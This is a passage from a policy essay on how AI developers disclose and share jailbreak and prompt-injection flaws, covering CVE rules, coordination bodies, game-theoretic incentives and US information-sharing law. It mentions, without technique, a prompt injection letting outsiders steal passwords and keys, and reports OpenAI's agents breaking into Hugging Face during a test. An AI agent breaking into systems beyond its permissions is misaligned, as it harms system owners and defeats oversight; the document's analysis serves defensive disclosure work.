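CVE assignment had been technology neutral since 2024, as members of the programme's board explained in the We Speak CVE podcast episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*. GitLab, which competes with GitHub, had shown that a prompt-injection flaw could go through the normal process. The Next Web is therefore too generous to the vendors when it attributes their reluctance partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. It calls prompt injection a grey area because the behaviour comes from the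 model and the available mitigations are partial.

According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private discussion in GitLab's software. The flaw's record, CVE-2024-3303, appeared in February 2025 and lists the affected version ranges, which end at 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can tell from the record whether to update without learning how the attack works.

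Anthropic has also disclosed flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, in this way. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, a blog post by the security firm Expel, links to Anthropic's public advisories for CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2025-54795 and names a fixed version for each. Expel was tracking 50 CVEs associated with Claude, but the scanning technology covered only 44% of them, and the identifiers for the rest are of limited use until someone writes checks for them.

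Anthropic kept its weights closed in all these cases, so closed weights alone cannot explain why it published some flaws and not the one Guan reported. The type of flaw may explain this better. The two published flaws let an attacker run commands, and a new version could fix them. Guan's came from the way a model treats text, which is harder to fix completely. But GitLab's record shows that a vendor can publish that kind of flaw too.

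### What the CVE rules require for AI

The current CVE rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) from deciding whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and they list cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. A company that is a CNA therefore may not refuse an identifier just because the flaw is in a hosted model.

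It can still decline for other reasons. The rules recommend that a CNA disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the CNA or supplier needs to act or assess their risk. Guan's finding seems to meet the second condition, since users had to update. A jailbreak that a company has already blocked on its own servers usually doesn't meet it, because customers have nothing to install. Unless the jailbreak could cause significant harm, the company can stay silent and still follow the recommendation. The rules therefore give companies the most discretion over flaws in hosted services, where outsiders are least likely to notice a fix.

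They also bind only organisations that have become CNAs. A disclosure expert at the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, told Infosecurity Magazine that he would welcome AI companies as CNAs and mentioned Anthropic as a potential one.

Many jailbreaks probably fall outside the CVE system. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a chatbot that explains how to make a poison need not harm any of them. The program's rules also advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A filter for dangerous questions looks very much like such a technique. However, a CVE Numbering Authority that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning an identifier.

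In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. The working group that wrote it said the problems mostly come from how products use AI models, not from the models themselves. This view is reasonable for a coding tool that leaks passwords, but less helpful when several developers' models have the same weakness.

Identifiers are also a poor way to link flaws across separately trained models. Two products get the same identifier if they share the vulnerable code; otherwise, the CNA should assign different ones. Two chatbots that are vulnerable to the same jailbreak would normally get different identifiers, so someone who read the record for one would have no automatic way of knowing that the other might be affected.

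Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is no secure way to use it, the vulnerable products share one identifier; otherwise, each gets its own. If language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, as The Next Web maintains, many agents built on the same model arguably share one prompt injection vulnerability. The GitLab record instead lists the problem as a defect in GitLab, which is probably more useful to an administrator because the record names a version to install.

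The duty to notify others mostly follows the supply chain. A supplier CNA that learns of a flaw in an outside component must tell the component's supplier if that supplier is also a CNA. For example, if Google found a flaw in a library that Gemini used, it might have to tell the company that made the library. But if Google learned of a jailbreak in Gemini, no rule would require it to warn Anthropic that Claude might have the same weakness.

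If a vendor is reluctant to assign an identifier, a researcher can still seek one by making the flaw public. The CNA with the most appropriate scope then has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't respond, the body that supervises CNAs in that area must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. This works only if the researcher is free and willing to publish. In practice, it also doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, because the rules advise against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available.

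The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover as researchers. The companies would have to notify suppliers before publishing and have people validate the findings. They could not assign identifiers for products whose suppliers are already CNAs. The trial should help with the many bugs that AI finds in other companies' software, but it does not create a way for AI developers to tell each other about flaws in their models.

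### Carrying a report to several developers

Lauren McIlvenny leads the AI security incident team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which CERT/CC is also part of. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says she thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal structure for reporting them. She also says that people who do report a flaw often send it to one vendor without checking whether other vendors' products have the same structural weakness.

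She wants AI researchers to learn the established security processes and change them where necessary. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* gives some support for adapting existing processes. The page began as a list of difficulties with internet-connected devices, which CERT/CC studied in 2014 and 2015. CERT/CC later recognised that many of these difficulties also occur in AI systems. If so, part of the trouble comes from the technology being new, as it did with connected devices.

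CERT/CC runs a platform called VINCE for coordinating the disclosure of flaws that affect several vendors. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build the technology into their own products. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. This means the researcher does not have to persuade each company separately or rely on one company to decide by itself whether to contact a competitor.

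Proposals for adapting this system to AI are a few years old. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that reports of harm from AI relied largely on improvised arrangements, and proposed a structured process covering more than security vulnerabilities. Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws. The workshop led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which McIlvenny co-wrote.

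FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw and starts with three yes-or-no questions. The first two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the answers determine which questions come next. The third is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system sends the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

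A FLARE-AI report can have up to 30 fields, but the reporter has to fill in only six. FLARE-AI produces the report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. If the report names a particular model, the system suggests sending it to the model's developer and the relevant coordinators and databases. The reporter chooses who receives it, and FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

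Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Their system could save a lot of this work, but when they released it on 1 July 2026 it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. It is not yet known whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

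Even a complete system for sharing flaw reports would help mainly with flaws that outsiders discover. A researcher can send one report to five developers whether or not those developers want to talk to each other. But if a company discovers a jailbreak in its own logs, no outsider has a report to send. Closed development makes misuse easier to monitor, but other developers benefit from that only if the company decides to tell them what it finds.

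### Flaws that nobody can completely fix

There is a serious argument for keeping some AI flaws quiet, because an advisory about a jailbreak or prompt injection technique that can be only partly fixed may mostly help attackers. A collection of such reports would also be an attractive target, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk of centralising information about unfixed flaws.

Developers can reduce the risk by telling one another privately before anything becomes public. With a coordinator such as CERT/CC, each company could test its own models and strengthen its defences during an embargo, although each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. The end of the embargo is also harder to set than for ordinary software, where the release of a patch is a natural date. If a flaw has no complete fix, the companies would have to agree on another date, such as the day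 each has its best available mitigation in place.

A developer can disclose a flaw publicly without explaining how to exploit it. A CVE record identifies the affected product and the type of flaw, and the CVE Program allows CNAs to restrict access to additional details. The program also recommends assigning identifiers whether or not a fix is available. In the GitHub case, a short advisory naming the vulnerable versions would have given users most of what they needed, so danger to the public was a weak reason for silence. Silence is easier to justify for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, but the company that runs it can still warn other developers privately.

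Anthropic already makes delayed disclosure easier to check by publishing a hash when it reports a flaw in someone else's open-source software. The hash is a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can practically work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can confirm that they match. In *About this dashboard*, Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from the record.

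An AI developer could do the same for flaws in its own models. The hashes would show the public how many flaws the developer had recorded but not disclosed, and for how long, though they would not help a competitor defend itself.

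## Why competing developers share or withhold what they know

A developer that finds a jailbreak in its logs can usually decide whether to warn its competitors. Warning them takes staff time and may embarrass the company, while most of the benefit goes to other firms. Economists studied much the same decision in the early 2000s, after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged American industries to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Reporting to these centers was voluntary and brought no reward.

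### Sharing as a way to save money

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each protect one set of data. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. Extra spending makes a breach less likely, but every dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm stops when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. In symbols, firm 1 chooses its spending x₁ to minimise

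P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

where P is the probability of a breach at firm 1, L₁ is what a breach would cost it, x₂ is firm 2's spending, and θ₂ is the portion of its security information that firm 2 shares, from 0 to 1.

In the simplest version, shared information is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. In one example, two firms would spend 10 and 8 if they shared nothing. If the first shares a quarter of its information and the second shares half, each can cut its spending by the amount it receives, so x₁ = 10 − 0.5x₂ and x₂ = 8 − 0.25x₁. The firms then spend about 6.9 and 6.3, for a total of about 13.1 instead of 18, and both are as secure as before.

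Gordon and colleagues prove that sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost if someone enforces it at no cost. But sharing doesn't always make the firms safer. In one of their examples, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost. But their calculation leaves out effects on firms outside the arrangement, and in AI the people harmed by a flaw are often outsiders. If a jailbroken chatbot helps a fraudster, the victim may never have used it. Sharing could therefore save developers money while leaving the public slightly worse off.

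The firms also free-ride. Each relies on the other's efforts and contributes too little itself, because it ignores the benefit to its partner when it sets its security budget. In the first example, the firms' combined costs would be lowest if the first firm spent about 6.4 and the second about 8.5, but the second spends only 6.3.

Free-riding also gives firms a reason to stop sharing. If one firm shares more, its partner can spend less on security, and so learns less that it could share in return. Sharing therefore leaves the first firm worse off, even though passing on the information costs it nothing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves will not share at all.

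They reach this result under assumptions that largely favour sharing. They leave out damage to a firm's reputation, and they assume that neither firm profits from the other's breach, to study subtler obstacles. A less favourable assumption is that outside information never makes a firm's own spending more productive. That seems reasonable for a list of hostile internet addresses, but a report of a new jailbreak might show a developer where to look for related ones. The developer might then spend more on testing and have more to share in return.

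Under their remedy, the center charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and pays it an amount equal to the losses they would expect if everybody shared fully and spent the right amount. A firm that behaves well breaks even on average. The center would need to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, which would be very difficult for AI flaws whose victims are strangers.

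### When competition encourages sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by including customers. In its model, two firms that sell similar products first decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices.

A firm that shares security information may lose customers if the information leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that NGSS, a security company, cut ties with CERT/CC in January 2003, claiming that CERT/CC had passed NGSS's vulnerability reports to potential competitors. But a firm that receives information may gain customers who believe it can protect them better.

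Sharing security information with a rival can benefit a firm even though it helps the rival attract customers. A rival with more demand for its product can charge more, which lets the first firm charge more too. This easing of price competition is worth most when customers regard the two products as close substitutes, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more in such markets. They also find that larger firms share more than smaller ones. A larger firm spreads its security spending over more sales, so it has reason to spend more, and in their model spending and sharing each increase the incentive for the other.

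They also find that if one firm joins a sharing arrangement first and promises to share a lot, the second shares more than it otherwise would, and both earn higher profits.

This is good news for AI, where a few large companies sell rather similar chatbots, only if customers are reassured, on balance, when a competitor shares. If they aren't, Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything. A business choosing between Claude and Gemini probably doesn't know whether Anthropic warned Google about a jailbreak last month, so it can hardly reward either company for sharing.

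The result can also weaken when security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers a rival's cost per customer, and the rival may respond by cutting its prices. AI developers probably have such costs, since a filter that checks every request costs more to run as requests increase. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that firms share truthfully, and acknowledge that they might not without further incentives.

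The two papers thus disagree mainly about whether the market rewards a company for sharing. Both call for rigorous empirical studies of how much members of such centers share. Gordon and colleagues could offer only a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

Two stock market studies, from 2003 and 2004, found that companies lost market value after announcing a breach. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) cite them in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* and therefore assume that disclosure costs a firm more than it gains from grateful customers, which puts them closer to Gordon and colleagues.

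Contributions to the US government's automated system for exchanging technical signs of attack appear lopsided. According to the Internet Governance Project, the system had 65% fewer participants in 2024 than at its 2020 peak, and a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. This looks like free-riding, but it might also mean that most companies saw little point in the system. The Internet Governance Project favors the second explanation, noting that recipients often ignore the data because it lacks the context they need to act on it. We can't infer from either explanation whether close competitors share more than distant ones.

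### An illustrative example

A small example with invented numbers shows how these incentives might work between two AI developers, A and B. A finds a flaw in its own model. The probability that the flaw also affects B's model is 0.6, and the probability that B has missed it is 0.7. If both are true, someone exploits the flaw with probability 0.2, and B loses $50 million. If a warning would let B prevent the whole loss, being told is worth

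b = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × $50m = $4.2m.

Researchers have shown that some jailbreaks written for one developer's model also work on other developers' models, though how often they do varies widely.

Telling B costs A $1m (c) in staff time, embarrassment and any legal risk. Suppose B has also found an equally useful flaw it could report to A. The table shows each developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with both staying silent.

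| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A +3.2, B +3.2 | A −1, B +4.2 |
| A withholds | A +4.2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

A is $1m better off if it withholds, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so in a single exchange both withhold and each misses a gain of $3.2m. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

But AI developers find flaws repeatedly, so they can make future sharing depend on past behaviour. Suppose one failure to share ends cooperation for good. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to this one, so that at δ = 0.9 a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. Sharing indefinitely is worth 3.2/(1 − δ), while withholding brings 4.2 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if δ is at least c/b = 1/4.2, or about 0.24.

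That is a low threshold, but it ignores the possibility that A profits from B's misfortune. Naghizadeh and Liu include this among the costs of disclosure, because customers of a firm that suffers an attack may switch to its competitor. If A gains a share s of B's expected loss, then warning B means giving up s × b as well as paying c. With s = 0.3, telling B costs A $2.26m instead of $1m, and the threshold becomes

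c/b + s = 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.54.

Each developer would still gain $1.94m per round from sharing. But if s were above about 0.76, the threshold would exceed 1, and sharing would not be worthwhile however patient the developers were.

B's misfortune might also hurt A. A frightening incident at one AI company could put customers off chatbots in general, or lead to rules that burden every developer. In the example, if A lost more than about 24 cents for every dollar B lost, A would warn B even if they dealt only once and B gave nothing in return. Adversarial distillation is one such shared threat. It can create a cheap competitor to every developer, so developers have begun to pool information about it.

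A threshold of 0.54 is easier to meet when rounds are short. If A and B find flaws worth sharing every month, a stable company should easily give next month more than half the weight of this one. If they find such flaws only every few years, A may doubt that B will still be a useful partner when the next one turns up.

### What closed development changes

The calculation assumes that B always notices when A withholds something, but to notice, B would have to know what A knew. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that this is a general problem with sharing arrangements, which exist to get firms to reveal private information that others can't verify.

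Suppose B notices a failure to share only with probability q, and never accuses A falsely. If A withholds once, it avoids the full loss from sharing, C = c + s × b, and loses its future gains only with probability q. Sharing then lasts if δ is at least C/(C + q(b − C)).

| How often the partner notices | Threshold if s = 0 | Threshold if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| One time in four | 0.56 | 0.82 |
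| One time in ten | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Closed development probably makes it harder to notice when a developer withholds security information. If a developer published its weights, a competitor could compare two versions of the model and see that the newer one resists a particular jailbreak, which would suggest that the developer had known about it. The competitor can learn much less from a closed model's refusals. But published weights wouldn't reveal the developer's incident records, so some withholding would be hard to notice even under open development.

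The problem may also be manageable. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can keep cooperating if an outside body rates their reports, even if its ratings are sometimes wrong. Without such a body, firms can keep cooperating by telling each other whether they think the others are keeping to the agreement. If A published dated hashes of its undisclosed flaws, B could later check when A first recorded one.

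Closed development also makes it harder to know which flaws are common to several models. The probability of 0.6 in the example is A's and B's estimate, which they have to make without seeing each other's weights or training data. If both put it at 0.2, they would value a warning at only $1.4m, and the threshold when neither gains from the other's losses would rise from 0.24 to 0.71. If they put the probability below about 0.14, a warning would seem worth less than it costs to give. A could try its jailbreak on B's public chatbot, if B's terms allow it, but that wouldn't work for flaws that only appear inside B's systems. Developers who wrongly believe that their flaws are unique to their own models will share too little even when they trust each other.

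Finally, a useful report may reveal trade secrets. To explain why a jailbreak works, A might have to describe how it trained the model to refuse requests or what each of its filters does. If disclosing this raised A's cost of telling B from $1m to $3m, the threshold when A gains nothing from B's losses would rise to 0.71. A could leave out the explanation and send only the prompt, which would be safer for A but less helpful to B. An open-weight developer has less to hide, although many also keep their training data and methods secret.

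### What open-weight developers would face too

Most of the reasons to withhold information in the example remain if both A and B publish their weights. Telling B still takes staff time and embarrasses A, and A may still win customers when B has a security incident. Telling B costs A the same $2.26m when s = 0.3 and c = $1m. The free-riding that Gordon and colleagues describe doesn't depend on secret weights either, and could occur between two banks or two airlines.

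The gain from a rival's losses is also the only one of these obstacles that can prevent sharing even when each side sees everything the other does and the benefit of a warning clearly outweighs the burden of giving it. If this gain is large in AI, publishing weights would do little to make developers share more. If it is small, closed developers could share a good deal. Closed development makes sharing more burdensome in some ways, but most of the motive to withhold comes from competition, so the economics gives rather limited support to Wong's claim that closed development inherently discourages sharing.

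Open-weight developers also have a weakness as partners. They can't monitor people who run their own copies, so they may learn about fewer attacks. Suppose B publishes its weights and has something useful to report only a third as often as A. A then receives information worth an average of $1.4m a round in return for reports that cost it $1m each, so its threshold is 0.71. If A also gains 30% of B's losses, the full cost of sharing is $2.26m, which is more than A receives, so it will never share on these terms. A closed developer might therefore be more willing to exchange information with another closed developer than with an open-weight one.

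More members could make up for some of this. In the simplest arrangement Naghizadeh and Liu describe, each member gains a fixed amount from every other member that shares. If five developers all share, each is better off as long as one partner's information is worth more than a quarter of what a developer loses by sharing. The gain shrinks if the developers keep reporting the same flaws, and four partners are harder to monitor than one.

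### Signs of reluctance

In April 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, sent technology companies 11 questions and asked for answers by 1 May. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the office asked which information-sharing mechanisms the companies used and whether these had gaps. It also asked them to list their most critical systems and explain what would happen if attackers compromised those systems.

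The office also met about 30 industry representatives on 28 April, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. Politico's *White House presses tech companies for support on AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) quotes people with knowledge of the discussions, who said some representatives found the questions vague. Two of these people said some representatives were uncomfortable disclosing internal security practices to the government without a clear justification. Politico also reports that attendees were asked to sign non-disclosure agreements, so any more specific objections may never become public.

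TechTarget's later *News brief*, which an editor prepared with the help of AI tools, states that some companies have been hesitant to share sensitive information, but its sister site Cybersecurity Dive had only predicted that companies were unlikely to share certain details. Neither Politico nor Cybersecurity Dive reports any company's answers, and the list of recipients is not public.

The companies' discomfort in this episode is weak evidence about sharing between rivals, because they were wary of the government for reasons unrelated to competition. Anthropic, for example, was suing the administration at the time over its designation as a supply chain risk. Most of the questions also concerned the companies' own networks and their use of AI for defence, and a company might refuse to list its critical systems but still warn a competitor about a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues offer more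 relevant evidence, having found little sign that AI developers pass flaw reports to competitors.

In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was still saying that a flexible structure for sharing between industry and government "needs to be built", according to CIO Dive (2026).

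## What the law protects, deters and compels

An engineer who wants to warn a competitor about a jailbreak will usually have to ask their own company's lawyers first. The lawyers have little to gain if the exchange goes well and may be blamed if it goes badly. Antitrust, trade secret, liability, export control and public records laws all give them reasons to hesitate. A US statute from 2015 removes some of the risk for some kinds of information. Several newer laws require companies to report certain incidents to a government agency.

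### What the lawyers fear

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or otherwise agree not to compete. A jailbreak report does none of this, but an engineer discussing one might disclose competitively sensitive information, such as a release delay caused by the flaw or the cost of running a new filter. Joint action is riskier than discussion. If several developers share information about a customer and all close its accounts, the customer may call it a boycott. One person interviewed by Security Magazine warned that a company reporting adverse information about a competitor could be accused of only wanting to injure that competitor.

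In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to calm these fears. They jointly stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. This supports the Internet Governance Project's view that the antitrust obstacle is a myth, at least for attack techniques. The statement is less reassuring about sharing information on dangerous capabilities, such as a new model's ability to help design a pathogen. Other developers may need to know about such a capability, but they would also learn how good a competitor's next model will be.

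Trade secret law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so a company that describes its filters to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement may lose the protection. With an agreement, the recipient takes on some of the risk, because the sender may accuse it of copying if it later builds a similar filter. Trade secret law is the only legal deterrent that clearly affects closed developers more than open ones, since a company that has published its weights can no longer claim them as secrets.

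Developers worry about liability because a report is dated evidence of what they knew. If a fraudster later uses the same jailbreak to cheat a pensioner, her lawyer will want to see the report and know why the flaw was still there. A report may also contain other people's information. To describe a suspicious account, a developer might have to share the prompts of a user who turns out to be innocent.

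US export controls cover technology as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, and some of what their security teams would want to share, such as working attack code, might be controlled. The rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can freely obtain. A developer could therefore need a licence to send a finding privately to a competitor's foreign engineer, but not to publish it where attackers could also read it.

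Public-records law matters only when the government receives the information. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), journalists and competitors can ask agencies for documents. The law exempts confidential business information, but the agency first decides whether the exemption applies, and a court may disagree.

There seems to be no public case of anyone challenging an exchange of AI security information on any of these five grounds. This is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their agreement to share such information only in March 2025, and they share it in private.

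In June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that industry needed clear guidance on which security-related information companies could share under existing antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to agencies. He added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable. That is understandable because developers who share information about distillation are cooperating to keep out cheaper competitors as well as to protect safeguards.

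Meserole was asking for clarification of existing law, not an exemption from it, and said he would not lobby for specific measures. His own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, shows that large companies can manage the uncertainty. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a legal structure for sharing that is meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and under which recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. Six of the richest companies in the world can afford to negotiate such terms, but a small developer may find it cheaper not to share information.

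There is some evidence that these fears affect behaviour. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, multiple experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) adds that experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily. These are informed opinions, but they don't establish how much more companies would share if the uncertainty went away.

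### What the 2015 Act covers

Congress tried to remove this kind of uncertainty with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often shortened to CISA 2015 and easily confused with CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The Act lets private companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A cyber threat indicator describes or identifies a threat. A defensive measure could be a rule that blocks a known attack, for example.

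The legal protections cover most of what the lawyers fear. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists exemptions from antitrust liability and from federal and state disclosure requirements, as well as protection from liability for sharing. CISA explained these protections to AI companies in a January 2025 guide to working with its cyber defence partnership. According to CISA (2025), sharing information with the government does not waive legal privilege, and agencies may not use the information in regulatory enforcement. The Act's general override of other laws seems to apply to export controls too, although Meserole evidently does not consider the question settled.

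To qualify for the protections, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The antitrust exemption does not permit competitors to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, notes that companies have stronger protection when they send information through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), because those channels shield them from lawsuits over sharing it.

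That wording does not cover the flaw itself. A developer might be safe from a lawsuit for telling others about a jailbreak, but the pensioner could still sue it over the harm the jailbreak caused. The Act's trade secret protection also covers only information that a company gives to the federal government, so two developers who exchange secrets directly still need a contract.

Whether the Act helps AI developers depends mainly on how it defines an indicator. The definition includes information about malicious reconnaissance, security vulnerabilities, ways to defeat a security control, and the harm an incident has caused. A security control is a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it.

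The prompt injection that Aonan Guan reported fits easily, because it let outsiders steal passwords and access keys. So does a method of stealing a model's weights. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison is as hard to classify here as in the CVE system. A lawyer could argue that the jailbreak damages the system's integrity by making it do what its owner forbade, but a cautious lawyer would not want to test that argument in court.

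It is also doubtful that the Act covers adversarial distillation, because it excludes actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service. A distiller who pays for an account and asks millions of questions may be doing little more than that. The exclusion might not apply if the distiller had a business contract, used stolen credentials or broke into a system. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the law should "absolutely" have new definitions for such things as distillation attacks.

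An agent's misbehaviour can count as a threat if it endangers a computer system, because the definition depends on the action and does not require the attacker to be a person. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a description of how they got in would therefore have been an indicator. An explanation of why they tried, including how OpenAI had trained them and set up the test, probably would not have been. That explanation might be more useful to other developers, who could be about to make the same mistake in their own training.

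The Act does not mention artificial intelligence. The House has passed a defence bill that would change this. Section 1706 of the bill would define AI, update the guidance on sharing and extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Because the doubt is about what counts as a threat, updated guidance could help a good deal if it gave examples such as jailbreaks, but a definition of AI alone would not.

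### A law on short extensions

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through a series of temporary measures. Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, dates the first lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and the second from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February renewal applied retroactively, but a lawyer advising a company in October 2025 could not have known that it would.

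A further stopgap in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) identifies the stopgap as Public Law 119-103. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is holding up a longer renewal over a provision that has little to do with cybersecurity. It would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to extend the Act for ten years and has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency.

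At the beginning of December 2026 the Act was still in force, but it was unclear for how long. The defence bill that would extend it to 2035 had stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 in July. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key lawmakers feared the annual defence bill might fail for the first time in decades. The Act and government funding were due to expire on the same day, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes another stopgap funding bill as apparently inevitable. Earlier stopgaps had also extended the Act, so another short extension was the most likely outcome.

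The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter. About a month into the first, a senior CISA official said that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He had reason to sound positive, but Daniel, who does not work for the government, also told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change".

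Daniel did think the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and AI developers are among those newcomers. An established cybersecurity company can rely on existing contracts, contacts and habits to keep sharing through six weeks without the Act. A developer that has never told a competitor about a flaw must first persuade its lawyers, who might reasonably suggest waiting to see what Congress does. Because the lapses were short and most people expected a renewal, they also provide little evidence of what would happen if the protections ended permanently.

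### Protection without much sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a test of the opposite case, in which companies have the protection but can choose whether to use it. AIS is the government's programme for carrying out the Act's sharing requirements. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. The machines then exchange indicators, such as the address of a malicious website, in real time.

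AIS lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2024, according to the Internet Governance Project's figures, even though the Act's protections were fully in force. The Congressional Research Service notes that AIS mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. The Act in effect requires the federal government to share information, as Lawfare points out, but leaves sharing voluntary for companies.

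Official reviews of the Act are more favourable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that policies and actions under the Act have helped federal and other bodies share threat information with each other. GovCIO Media's *Shutdown Turns Focus to Cyber Information-Sharing Law* reports that the DHS inspector general found that CISA had met the law's requirements by maintaining guidance. These findings are compatible with the poor figures for AIS, because an agency can meet its legal requirements without persuading companies to take part. Companies can also exchange indicators through industry bodies or by telephone, with the same legal protection, and AIS does not record those exchanges.

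The decline of AIS is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the government's programme than with the Act. Still, it shows that companies do not start sharing just because it is legally safe; they also need something useful in return. Even a thriving AIS would offer AI developers little, because it is good at sending hostile addresses to firewalls that can block them. A firewall can do little about a jailbreak that works on one version of a chatbot when the user repeats a polite request.

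### Meetings without the old protection

Some useful security information is shared in conversation rather than as lists of indicators. For many years companies held these conversations with the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). CIPAC was exempt from the federal law that requires advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public, so operators of banks, power grids and other essential services could discuss weaknesses together in private.

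DHS ended the CIPAC council in March 2025. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, distinguishes CIPAC's protection for joint conversations between several companies and the government from the 2015 Act's protection for threat indicators. In February 2026, it reported that companies still had no confirmation that CIPAC's planned replacement, ANCHOR, would offer the same legal protections. Some industry representatives said they had heard almost nothing about ANCHOR.

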